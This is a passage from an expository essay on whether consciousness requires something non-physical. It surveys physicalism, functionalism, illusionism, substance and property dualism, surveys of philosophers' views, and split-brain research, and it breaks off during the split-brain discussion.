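# Does consciousness require something non-material? The case for and against dualism, panpsychism, idealism and non-dual views

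## What the question asks

The mind–body problem is the question of how conscious experience relates to the physical world. People have pains, thoughts and sensations of colour, and they also have brains made of the same kinds of particles as rocks and rivers. Physicalists think everything, including consciousness, is physical or nothing over and above the physical. Dualists think consciousness is a second basic ingredient of the world. Panpsychists also think consciousness is basic, and that it is present throughout nature, perhaps in very simple forms in particles. Idealists think reality is fundamentally mental and the physical world depends on mind. Adherents of non-dual views, which are best known from Indian and Tibetan traditions, describe an awareness with no division between a subject and its objects.

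Physicalism is the most common position today, but Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, notes that most philosophers seem to have been dualists or idealists until the 1950s or 1960s. Science changed their views. Conscious states turned out to depend closely on brain states, physical events seemed to need only physical causes, and biologists explained most of what had once seemed mysterious about life. Many people expected science to explain consciousness too, and many still do. Dissenters think this is unlikely to work because consciousness differs in an important way from life and disease. They use the word "consciousness" in a narrower sense than the everyday one.

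### Experience and function

Someone who touches a hot pan pulls the hand away, attends to the burn, remembers it and can tell a doctor where it hurts. Mørch calls these abilities functional consciousness. The burn also hurts, and that feeling is an example of phenomenal consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like for someone to see red or feel pain. The dispute is about this kind of consciousness, and from here on "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness.

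Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) popularized the phrase "what it is like." Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if and only if there is "something that it is like" to be that creature. Here "like" refers to how things seem to the creature, not to resemblance. Bats find their way by echolocation, and a zoologist could know a great deal about a bat's ears and brain without knowing how the echoes seem to the bat.

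Mørch finds two ideas in the phrase. One is that an experience exists for a subject. Several people can look at the same chair from different sides, but only one person has a given headache, and everyone else must infer it from that person's words and behaviour. The other is that an experience has a quality. According to science, the redness of an apple is the way its surface reflects some wavelengths of light and absorbs others, but a person can experience redness in a dream, with no red object nearby.

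Nagel argued that any account of the mind in terms of functions is logically compatible with there being no experience at all. Functionalists disagree. Roughly, they define pain as whatever state makes a creature aware of bodily damage and leads it to avoid more, so they hold that any creature with a state that does all this is in pain. The word "consciousness" has two meanings, and part of the disagreement is over whether they refer to two different things.

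### The hard problem

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the questions about consciousness into "easy" problems and a "hard" one. The easy problems concern how the brain performs functions such as telling stimuli apart, focusing attention, controlling behaviour and producing verbal reports. Solving them may take decades of laboratory work, but Chalmers called them easy because researchers know that a solution would identify the mechanism that performs the function.

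The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any physical process. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), it seems perfectly explicable why animals evolved to process information, but it remains unclear why a first-person experience should come with the processing. Suppose a neuroscientist traced every step from light striking the retina to the mouth forming the word "red". Each step would explain the next, and the scientist would also learn which brain states go with experiences of red. On Chalmers's view, the scientist would still not know why those states come with any experience, or with that one in particular.

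According to the summary in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023), Chalmers concludes from this that the properties of experience are distinct from physical ones, so no physical explanation could account for them. He attributes the difficulty to the nature of experience rather than to the limits of human intelligence or the immaturity of neuroscience. The paper's title offers a rival explanation, that the puzzle comes from the way human minds work. A person can therefore agree that nobody has explained why brains have experiences and still think that experiences are brain processes. Moving from the gap in explanation to a claim about what exists takes further argument, which usually involves zombies (imagined physical duplicates of people, with no experience) or Mary, an imagined scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never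 seen any.

### What counts as physical

"Non-material" in the question is best read as "non-physical". Philosophers mostly ask whether consciousness is physical, because "material" suggests solid stuff with mass and extension, a picture that physics abandoned long ago. Many particles have no mass, and physicists can treat them as points without size. If consciousness turned out to be a pattern in an electromagnetic field, it would not be material in the old sense, but physicalists could accept this without changing their view.

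"Physical" is hard to define. The obvious proposal is that physical properties are the ones physics describes, but that could mean today's physics or the completed physics of the future. Today's physics is incomplete and in some respects false, since its two main components, quantum mechanics and relativity theory, contradict each other. If "physical" means "described by today's physics", physicalism is false for reasons unrelated to the mind. Nobody knows what completed physics will contain. It might include immortal souls, which would then count as physical, and physicalism would rule nothing out. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this difficulty in 1969, and it is now called Hempel's dilemma.

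This report follows Mørch, who avoids the dilemma by placing two restrictions on the completed physics. "Physical" will mean describable by a completed physics that is roughly continuous with today's and does not treat consciousness, or anything like a precursor of it, as fundamental. The second restriction matters more, because continuity is a matter of degree and physicists have accepted some very strange additions to their subject while still counting them as physical. The second restriction also makes physicalism a claim that could turn out wrong. If the final theory had to include experience among its basic ingredients, physicalism would be false, even if the theory were still called physics.

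The definition relies on two more terms, "fundamental" and "constitution". Something is fundamental if nothing more basic makes it up or explains it. One thing constitutes another if the second is nothing over and above the first, as a statue is nothing over and above shaped marble. Arguments about the brain often confuse constitution with causation. Fire causes smoke, which is something further, but once marble has the right shape, the statue is already there. When people say that the brain "produces" consciousness, they could mean either relation. A dualist can accept that brains cause experiences. Physicalists make the stronger claim that physical processes constitute them.

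### What a "non-material substrate" could be

Someone who thinks consciousness requires something non-material might believe in a soul or self that is distinct from the body and has the experiences. René Descartes held this view, which philosophers call substance dualism. The idealist George Berkeley also believed in non-physical minds that have experiences, but he denied that matter exists independently of minds.

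Property dualists, of whom Chalmers is the leading modern example, hold that the brain has ordinary physical properties, such as mass and electrical activity, and that some of its states also have phenomenal properties, which the physical ones do not constitute. "Substrate" is a slightly misleading word for this position, because the non-physical part is a feature of the brain and not a separate object.

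A much broader claim is that all of reality is fundamentally mental. Idealists accept this, as do those non-dual thinkers who regard undivided awareness as the ground of everything. Panpsychists accept it with a qualification. They hold that the physical world is real and add no soul to it, but they think experience is part of the basic nature of matter, which is therefore not purely physical by the definition above. Physicalists reject the soul, the extra properties and the mental foundation.

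These differences affect what would count as evidence. A well-documented case of someone having experiences while their brain was completely inactive would strongly support belief in souls. It would count against property dualism nearly as much as against physicalism, because property dualists and physicalists both expect experience to stop when the brain does. In some ways property dualists are closer to physicalists than to idealists, because they also believe in a physical world that exists whether or not any mind perceives it.

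*Illuminating consciousness*, a review of the science, sorts the options into physicalism, idealism, dualism and dual-aspect monism. Dual-aspect monists hold that there is one kind of stuff, with a physical aspect and a mental (or "protomental") one. Mørch classifies the most important form of panpsychism as dual-aspect monism. The table gives panpsychism and non-dual metaphysics their own rows.

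| View | What is fundamental | How the rest fits in |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | The physical | Physical processes constitute consciousness |
| Dualism | The physical and consciousness, as distinct things or distinct kinds of property | Causes or basic laws of nature connect the two |
| Panpsychism | Consciousness, present throughout nature | Human minds derive from simpler or more basic forms of consciousness |
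| Dual-aspect monism without panpsychism | One stuff with a physical aspect and a protomental one, which is not yet experience | The protomental aspect gives rise to consciousness |
| Idealism | Mind | The physical world depends on mind |
| Non-dual metaphysics | Awareness without subject or object | Selves and things are appearances within awareness |

### Two meanings of "non-dual"

In Western philosophy of mind, a non-dualist, usually called a "monist", is someone who rejects dualism and believes in one basic kind of stuff. Physicalists and idealists are both monists, though they disagree about whether that stuff is physical or mental. Calling a view non-dual in this sense therefore doesn't specify which kind of stuff it takes to be basic.

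In contemplative traditions, the duality is between the subject and the object of experience. Ordinary experience seems to have both. It belongs to someone, and much of it is about something, as a thought about cats is about cats. Philosophers call this second feature intentionality. Non-dual consciousness is said to be awareness without a subject or an object. The full claim is that awareness is fundamentally like this, and that the sense of being a subject who faces a world comes later.

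A person can accept that some meditators have experiences with no felt subject without concluding that reality consists of subjectless awareness. A physicalist could regard those experiences as unusual states of the brain, and a substance dualist could accept the same reports. The definition of consciousness raises another difficulty. Nagel defined consciousness as something it is like *for* the organism, which appears to include a subject in the concept from the start. Some philosophers soften this by following David Hume, who held that the self was only a bundle of perceptions and no additional thing that has them. But even a bundle has a point of view, so Hume's position does not go as far as the contemplative claim.

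### How many people hold each view

The best figures on philosophers' views come from the PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in October and November 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most from English-speaking countries and the rest publishing in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. On the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism, while 15.9% gave another answer.

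PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 1,020 respondents answered a separate question about particular theories of consciousness, in which they could choose more than one. Functionalism led with 33.0%, followed by dualism with 22.0% and the identity theory, on which conscious states are specific physical states, with 13.3%. Panpsychism had 7.5% and eliminativism, the denial that consciousness really exists, had 4.5%. The list left out idealism, which appeared only in a question about the external world, where 6.6% favoured it.

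62.4% of respondents said there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 29.8% said there isn't. Non-physicalists and the undecided together make up only 48%, so a fair number of physicalists think the hard problem is real, unless the people who answered this optional question were very unrepresentative.

Physicalism loses its majority among philosophers, falling to 48.5%, when Bourget and Chalmers reweight the answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialisms and count people who skipped the question. The same kind of correction lowers dualism from 17.9% to 15.1% and raises panpsychism from 6.2% to 8.0%. The data give little support for the idea that philosophers are moving away from physicalism. In the mostly elite departments where a comparison with 2009 is possible, physicalism went from 56.5% to 57.4% and non-physicalism fell from 27.1% to 25.8%. The overall majority is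 thinner in 2020 because the survey reached a broader group of philosophers. *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!*, a post by a panpsychist on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, still welcomes the results as a sign that philosophers are slowly moving in the right direction. Panpsychism was not an option in 2009, so these surveys can't show how fast it has grown.

Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that a view's popularity among philosophers is a guide to its truth. They also left out questions from non-Western traditions because they found none that were both familiar to enough respondents and suited to multiple choice, so their survey has no figure for non-dual views.

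Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) have since surveyed neuroscientists in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*. They emailed about 280,000 researchers in spring 2025 and analysed 2,657 responses. Of these, 63.6% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, yet 36.7% agreed that a human being consists of two realities, one physical and one mental, which somehow interact. Respondents rated five positions separately, and the agreement rates add up to an average of about two positions endorsed per person. Only 38.2% thought that neuroscience can already explain subjective experience or will in future, so at least roughly a quarter of the sample accepted the reduction without endorsing that forecast. The response rate of 1.39% is far too low to treat the percentages as estimates for the whole field. The overlap between supposedly rival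 answers is probably the more useful finding.

Laypeople also seem to have no settled view on whether consciousness is physical. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgements about consciousness were mixed.

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked 247 attendees at two consciousness conferences in 2025 which theories they found most promising, allowing several answers. More attendees chose panpsychist theories (36, or 15%) than dualist (18, or 7%) or idealist ones (17, or 7%), but finding a theory promising is much weaker than believing it.

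## Physicalism: consciousness as a physical process

Much of the science of consciousness is a search for its basis in the brain. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) describe the goal as understanding the "biophysical basis" of consciousness, and they don't think the field is close to reaching it. They cite a review that found over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found only 15% of experiments on theories of consciousness challenged a theory. They also list the relation between experience and physical processes as unsolved. Physicalism guides a lot of this research, but researchers have not agreed on a physical theory of consciousness.

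Some physicalists are more confident. Whittenberger (2026), in the Skeptic magazine essay *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is a Soluble One*, writes that the evidence for materialism is too strong to take its rivals seriously. The evidence is that brain damage, drugs and sleep alter mental states in regular ways. But a dualist who thinks brain states cause experiences would expect the same regularities. J. J. C. Smart, a founder of modern physicalism, conceded in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) that no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the dualist view that the brain produces consciousness but consciousness has no physical effects.

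Smart's case rested on simplicity. Scientists seemed to be on their way to explaining everything else about living things in physical terms, and he found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the one exception. If sensations were something extra, special laws would have to tie them to the brain. Smart's opponents pointed out that physicists had accepted new basic laws before, such as those of electromagnetism. Smart expected more basic laws to be found, but he thought they would relate simple things like particles. A basic law that tied a sensation to an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike anything else in science.

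Smart compared dualism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who thought the earth began about 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but anyone who believed him had to accept millions of facts with no explanation. Smart admitted that his argument was "largely a confession of faith". He also said that simplicity favours physicalism only if no good philosophical argument forces people to be dualists. Later physicalists added that bodily movements seem to need only physical causes, so a non-physical pain would play no part in causing them.

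### Pain as a brain process

Smart and the psychologist U. T. Place defended the identity theory, which holds that a pain simply is a process in the brain. Philosophers usually call this process "C-fibre firing", a phrase based on outdated neuroscience that now stands for whatever brain process human pain turns out to be.

One objection to identifying pain with a brain process is that people talked about their pains for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. Aristotle, for example, thought the brain was there to cool the body. Place replied in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that the theory is not about what the word "pain" means. A cloud is a mass of water droplets, although "cloud" and "mass of droplets" have different meanings and people had to discover by observation that they refer to the same thing.

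Even if pain and a brain process always occur together, they might not be the same thing. The tides go with the phases of the moon, and nobody thinks those are the same thing. Place compared pain with lightning, which scientists do identify with a motion of electric charges. He argued that they can do so because the theory of electricity explains what ordinary observers report, since charges moving through the air produce the light that makes people say they saw a flash. To show that pain is a brain process, then, scientists would have to explain in terms of the brain what people report when they attend to their pains.

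Place thought this looked harder than it was because of a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy. Someone who stares at a bright light may afterwards see a green patch, though nothing in the room or the brain is green. According to Place, the person is having the sort of experience people normally have when they look at a green patch of light, and the experience itself does not have to be green. The fallacy is to conclude that there must be a green object on some inner screen.

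Smart gave a similar account of what people mean when they report sensations. Applied to pain, the report means roughly "Something is going on in me that is like what goes on when a pin is sticking into me." This description, which Smart called topic-neutral, leaves open whether what is going on is in a brain or a soul. A person who has never heard of neurons can therefore use it to report a brain process, just as someone can truthfully report that "somebody" telephoned without knowing it was the doctor.

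Smart called an objection from the philosopher Max Black the strongest he had to deal with. Black argued that even if pain is C-fibre firing, people seem to recognise it by the way it hurts, a property that does not appear in any physical description. Smart replied that people notice only that one experience resembles another, without being able to say how, but he wasn't sure that this was possible. Property dualists think Black's objection succeeds.

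### Pain as a role

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised another problem for the identity theory. If pain is one particular physical state, then every creature in pain must be in that state. In *The Nature of Mental States*, he took it as certain that octopuses feel pain, so the state would have to be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs, and in any extraterrestrials that can feel pain, but impossible in any creature that can't. He granted that this could be true. Octopus and mammal eyes are very similar although they evolved separately from different kinds of cells, and perhaps pain evolved in the same way. But the identity theorist needs every mental state to have the same physical basis across species, and the theory would fail if even hunger had a different basis in octopuses than in mammals.

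Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He pictured an organism as following a table of instructions that gives the probabilities of moving to other internal states and producing various movements, based on its current state and sensory inputs. To be capable of pain, a creature needs the right kind of table, which probably means having preferences, being able to learn from experience and having sensors that normally signal damage to its body. The table does not specify what the creature is made of.

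A later and more common version of the idea defines pain by its typical causes and effects instead of using a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which bodily injury causes pain, and pain causes a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning.

David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) combined this idea with the identity theory. He defined a mental state primarily as a state of a person that is apt to cause certain behaviour, and left it to scientists to find out which state that is. He thought it would be a brain state, and *A Materialist Fallacy of Mind* (1970) quotes him as rating this "nearly as good a bet" as the identification of the gene with DNA. His definition works better for pain than for beliefs. As Godfrey-Smith points out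 in *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland might do almost anything, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Functionalists now usually avoid this problem by defining mental states together, through their effects on one another as well as on behaviour.

These theories differ on what a mind could be made of. On the identity theory, a silicon android that screamed and nursed its burned hand would not be in pain as humans are, even if its inner organisation matched theirs exactly, because it has no C-fibres. Most functionalists think such an android would be in pain. Followers of Armstrong's early version would say that something plays the role of pain in the android, but that "pain" refers to one physical state in humans and another in androids. The standard objection to the identity theory is that it is chauvinistic about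 species. Ned Block raised the opposite worry about functionalism, that a very un-mindlike system, such as the economy of Bolivia, might happen to have the right organisation.

Functionalism doesn't imply physicalism. Putnam noted that a body together with a soul could have the functional organisation he described. Functionalists who are physicalists also claim that only physical states in fact play the roles that define mental states. If they are right, a mind needs no special material, physical or non-physical.

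### What happened to vitalism

Physicalists also appeal to the history of science. People once thought that stars and planets were made of a different kind of matter from things on earth, and that evil spirits caused disease. Scientists replaced these ideas with physical explanations, so perhaps they will eventually explain consciousness physically too. The favourite example is vitalism, the view that living things depend on some force or spirit that is absent from ordinary matter.

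Scientists gave up vitalism slowly. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, describes how chemists abandoned one part of it, the belief that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea in the laboratory. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius responded that urea must not be fully organic, and others noticed that Wöhler had got one of his ingredients from an animal's horn. Hermann Kolbe removed this second doubt in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur still argued, wrongly, that fermentation required living organisms.

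The philosopher John Searle has concluded that once scientists understand the brain's processes well enough, conscious matter will seem no more mysterious than living matter. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he argued that vitalists could not see how a physical mechanism could perform functions such as reproduction, growth and adaptation, and that they stopped doubting when biologists found the mechanisms. He grants that physical mechanisms can perform all the functions of the mind, but thinks the hard problem would remain. He adds that vitalists introduced the vital spirit to explain life's functions and could drop it when they found a better explanation, whereas experience is itself the thing that needs explaining.

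Daniel Dennett, the best-known physicalist critic of the hard problem, replied a year later in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*. He imagines a vitalist who accepts biologists' accounts of growth, metabolism and self-repair but complains that they leave out life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all those things without being alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist is wrong about what he can imagine, and that Chalmers has given no reason to think his own case is different. When Dennett lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, such as his delights and distractions and the way a memory of a death can move him to tears, he finds only functions. Without them, he writes, all that remains is a "weird conviction" in some people that something is left over.

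Dennett says nothing would still hurt if we took away pain's urge to pull away, the distress, the difficulty of thinking about anything else and the wish for it to stop. I suspect most readers will hesitate to agree. But Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, points out that this wouldn't settle the matter even if Dennett were right. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps no colour is left, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Pain might likewise need its functions without being only those functions. Chalmers adds that Dennett had to invent his vitalist because real vitalists never argued that way.

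LaPorte's history mostly supports Chalmers, since the question about organic chemicals was always one that experiments could answer. Garrett (2006) disagrees, arguing in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* that the analogy has merit. If Chalmers is right, past successes are weaker evidence for physicalism than they first appear, because they all explained what things do. They are still some evidence, because many early dualists doubted that matter could produce speech or intelligent behaviour, and that reason for dualism has largely gone.

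Physicalists can also answer Chalmers without agreeing with Dennett. Putnam observed that identity claims are meant to rule out certain questions. It is a mistake to ask why light accompanies electromagnetic radiation of certain wavelengths, because light is that radiation. If pain is a brain process, it is equally mistaken to ask why pain accompanies that process. Chalmers calls materialists who follow Dennett "type-A", and those who accept that there is a further question about experience but think physicalism can accommodate it "type-B". Type-B materialists still have to explain why the identity seems so arbitrary for pain, and many attribute this to the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences.

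### Illusionism

Illusionists, including Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, think that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. They do not deny that people feel pain. In a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, Frankish accepts that people see, hear, taste and feel pain, that these episodes affect them powerfully, and that they naturally talk about what the episodes are like. He rejects the theory that these episodes have phenomenal properties, or qualia, which are private felt qualities that are supposed to resist scientific explanation.

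An illusionist agrees that a burned hand hurts and that the victim needs help. Illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether the pain includes a quality beyond all its effects on the person. In the interview *Illusionism and its place in contemporary philosophy of mind* (Frankish and Sklutova 2022), Frankish says that people are wrong to believe in such a quality, but that their belief is a very interesting psychological fact about them. *Phenomenal Consciousness* compares the illusionist's project to a psychological explanation of why people believe in ghosts.

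Many philosophers think illusionism refutes itself. When a straight stick looks bent in water, its looking bent is an experience. Likewise, they argue, if pain seems to have a felt quality, that seeming is also an experience, so the illusionist assumes what he denies. Karak (2024) makes a similar objection in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*. Galen Strawson has called the denial of phenomenal consciousness the silliest claim ever made.

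Illusionists reply that "seeming" need not involve any felt quality. The word "red" represents redness without being red, and Frankish argues that the brain can likewise represent its own states as having phenomenal qualities even though nothing has them. For Shabasson (2021), to be under the illusion is to be disposed to unconsciously draw false conclusions about one's own sensory states. This avoids the contradiction, but the view is still hard to believe, because a person in pain is unlikely to accept that they are merely disposed to judge that the pain has a felt quality. Illusionists would have a much better case if they could show in detail how the brain produces that judgement. Frankish (2016) conceded in *Not Disillusioned* that they could offer only vague sketches, and Shabasson's theory is one attempt to do better.

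*What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* argues that every physicalist must accept illusionism, because physicalism and the ordinary idea of phenomenal consciousness cannot both be right. Most physicalists evidently disagree, since few respondents to the PhilPapers Survey chose eliminativism, the closest option offered.

### Why people believe they are conscious

Place and the illusionists came in different ways to the question of why people say and believe that consciousness is puzzling. In 2018 Chalmers named this the *meta-problem* of consciousness. In his terms it is an easy problem, or at least not a hard one, because talking and forming judgements are functions. Dualists and physicalists can both work on it.

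A solution could be awkward for anyone who believes in phenomenal consciousness. Someone who hears footsteps in the attic may believe in a ghost, but if loose pipes fully explain the noises, that person has lost their reason for the belief. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. For consciousness it goes as follows:

1. A physical account of the brain can explain why people believe they have phenomenal consciousness, without using phenomenal consciousness in the explanation.
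2. If so, people would hold the belief whether or not it was true, and it could be true only by luck.
3. Nobody has good reason to hold a belief that could be true only by luck.
4. Therefore, nobody has good reason to believe in phenomenal consciousness.

Nobody has yet produced the account that step 1 requires. The reason to expect one is that people say "I am conscious" by moving their mouths, and those movements seem to have ordinary physical causes. The argument's conclusion is also weaker than illusionism, since a belief can be true even if nobody has good reason to hold it. To reach illusionism, one must add that it is simpler not to believe in things that explain nothing.

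Realists, who think phenomenal consciousness exists, can respond in several ways. Identity theorists can reject step 1. If pain is C-fibre firing, then an explanation in terms of C-fibre firing is also an explanation in terms of pain, just as explaining a flood in terms of H₂O is explaining it in terms of water. Dualists who think consciousness acts on the brain can also reject step 1, by predicting that the physical explanation will prove incomplete.

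Chalmers wants to leave room for a complete physical explanation, so he needs a different answer. He argues that beliefs about experience are justified differently from beliefs about ghosts. Someone who believes in a ghost has inferred it from noises, but a person in pain is directly aware of the pain. That awareness justifies the belief, whatever caused the belief. An illusionist will point out that a zombie duplicate of the person would insist on the same thing. Chalmers can agree and say that the zombie is mistaken because it lacks the person's evidence.

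This position is consistent, but I think it has a serious drawback. If the physical explanation is complete, the person would have formed the same belief, with the same confidence, even if there had been no pain to be aware of. Physicalist realists don't have to accept this consequence, so the debunking argument is a bigger problem for some dualists than for them.

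## Dualism: consciousness as a second basic ingredient

Dualists agree that experience is something beyond the physical. Only some also believe in souls, and supporting that belief takes further argument.

Substance dualists believe in souls but disagree about how a person is related to one. Some hold that a person has a soul, and many hold that a person is a soul (Zimmerman 2005, *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*). Richard Swinburne is probably the best-known recent defender of substance dualism.

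Property dualists such as Chalmers attribute experience to the brain itself rather than to a soul. Mørch suggests that John Locke may have been the first to consider this, when he wondered whether matter might think. Scientifically minded dualists tend to prefer property dualism because it posits fewer kinds of thing. It also explains why nobody finds feelings apart from brains, if feelings can only belong to physical objects. Substance dualism leaves more room for an afterlife but does not guarantee one. The philosopher William Hasker thinks brains produce souls, and a soul produced that way might not outlast its brain.

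### Could a person exist without a body?

Descartes's most famous argument for the soul starts from what people can conceive. Howard Robinson quotes a version by Swinburne, which goes roughly like this:

1. I am a substance, a thing in its own right, and I am thinking.
2. I can conceive of myself thinking while I have no body.
3. I can't conceive of myself thinking while I don't exist.
4. So I am a substance that could conceivably exist with no body.
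5. So I am a soul, and thinking is my essence.

If a person really could exist without any body, they would not be the same thing as their body, since a body can't exist without itself. But step 4 is about what is conceivable, and people seem able to conceive of impossible things.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected in 1641 that people might be able to conceive of thinking without a body only because they don't know enough about thinking. Similarly, someone might know that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem. That person seems to conceive of a right-angled triangle that breaks the theorem, though no such triangle could exist.

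Modern dualists reply that the person who doubts Pythagoras's theorem has not thought hard enough, because a proof would expose the contradiction in denying it. They count something as conceivable only if no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in it, and they point out that nobody has found one in the idea of a mind without a body.

This answers Arnauld's example, but some impossibilities can't be discovered by reasoning. Before chemists worked out what water is made of, nobody could have found a contradiction in the idea of water without hydrogen. Yet most philosophers now agree with Saul Kripke that nothing without hydrogen could be water. The word "I" might likewise refer to a body, even if the speaker doesn't know it. Swinburne replies that people can use the word "water" without knowing what makes something water, whereas anyone who thinks "I" knows what they are referring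 to. But a person can be certain that they exist and still be wrong about what kind of thing they are.

A physicalist can also use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Many people can easily conceive of being nothing more than a living body. If conceivable things are possible, then a person could be identical to their body. But two distinct things could never have been one thing, so if a person could be identical to their body, they are. The two arguments can't both be right, so dualists need an independent reason to prefer theirs. Robinson agrees with Swinburne's conclusion but thinks Swinburne's argument fails, even in a revised form.

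The argument is awkward for property dualists too. Most dualists rely on a conceivability argument, usually the one about zombies. Cucu (2024), reviewing a book by Ralph Weir in *The Mind-Body Problem and Metaphysics*, describes Weir's "parity argument" that anyone who accepts such reasoning should accept mental substances as well as mental properties. If bodies without experience are possible because people can conceive of them, experience without bodies should be possible for the same reason. Mørch suggests property dualists can reply either that experiences could exist without belonging to anything, or that disembodied experience is possible in principle but contrary to the actual laws of nature.

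### One subject or a bundle?

Another argument for the soul starts from ordinary experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes a driver at a red light who watches protesters cross the road, feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have all these experiences together, beyond what each is like separately. Descartes said he could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing. Since everything material has parts, he concluded that the mind is not material. Recent versions of the argument go something like this:

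1. A person's experiences at any moment are unified.
2. They are unified because one subject, distinct from the experiences, has them all.
3. Such a subject has no parts.
4. Brains and other complex physical systems have parts.
5. So the subject is not a brain or any other complex physical system.

The case for step 3 is that dividing the experiences among several things seems to destroy their unity. If one person saw the protesters, another felt the wheel and a third heard the song, nobody would have the driver's whole experience. Dualists think the same would be true of three parts of a brain. Immanuel Kant replied that, for all we can tell, many things acting together might produce a single thought, just as the motions of a body's parts make up the body's motion. Descartes's failure to find parts in himself is weak evidence that he had none, because introspection doesn't reveal neurons.

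Followers of Hume reject step 2. On their bundle view, relations among experiences are enough to unify them. Many non-physicalists accept this, including some property dualists, and Spackman (2013) counts bundle theories among the major challenges to substance dualism. Barry Dainton, for example, thinks that being experienced together is a basic relation between experiences. Tim Bayne says that experiences are unified when they are parts of one larger experience, though Christopher Hill objects that he can't find this larger experience when he introspects.

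Bundle theorists might seem to be renaming unity instead of explaining it. Substance dualists have much the same problem, since saying that one simple thing has all the experiences doesn't explain why it has them together. Substance dualists can also argue that an experience needs someone to have it, and that a headache belonging to nobody makes no sense. A bundle theorist will reply that the headache belongs to somebody because it is part of a bundle.

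### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a band of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual scene and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left half can speak.

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, his student Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing patients by flashing words or pictures to one side of their view. When a word appeared on the left, patients typically said they had seen nothing, but they could use their left hand to pick out the object the word named. Joe, a well-known patient, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why.

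In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) described later tests with a contact lens that sent pictures to only one half of the brain. Patients using the right half recognised photographs of themselves and their families, gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, and even seemed to understand the need for fire insurance. Emotions spread to the speaking half, which could sometimes use them to help guess what the picture was, but the details of the picture did not spread. Sperry concluded that each half had its own private perceptions and memories.

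Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this conclusion in *Split brain* after extensive tests on two patients. The patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the screen, which fits the older findings. But they could respond to things on either side by speaking or by pointing with either hand, as Jarrett (2017) reports in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*. Their accuracy depended on where a picture appeared, not on how they answered. Pinto's team concluded that each patient's perception was divided but that each was still one conscious agent.

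Gazzaniga and several colleagues were unconvinced. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) argued that the two halves could be cueing each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, or through connections lower in the brain that the surgeons had left intact. Either half can also guide simple movements of either arm. In a 1971 study, one patient could name numbers flashed to his right hemisphere but took longer for larger numbers, and he admitted that he was counting silently until a number "stood out". Another patient saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, and his left hand drew a fire with a dog on top, never a hot dog.

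Pinto and Volz later reviewed the evidence with De Haan, Corballis and other colleagues in *Split-Brain* (2020). The group agreed that it was insufficient to show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They suggested asking each half of the brain to make a free choice by imagining something, and reading both choices from brain scans. Unrelated choices would count against a single mind.

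Newer results support the classic account of divided behaviour. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed. When the experimenter touched a finger, the patients correctly indicated the place on the same hand in 36 of 38 trials, but the matching place on the other hand in only 7 of 41, which is about chance. One woman insisted that she felt nothing when holding an object in her left hand, though she could accurately locate touches on that hand.

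A fourth patient still had about a centimetre of fibres because a congested artery had forced the surgeon to stop (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Six years later he showed no sign of disconnection on any test. There were few patients and trials, and tests of whether information crosses the brain can't directly show how many conscious subjects are present.

### What dualists can say about split brains

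If Sperry was right, cutting the fibres between the brain's hemispheres turned one subject into two. A soul without parts can't be divided, so substance dualists have to explain where the second subject came from.

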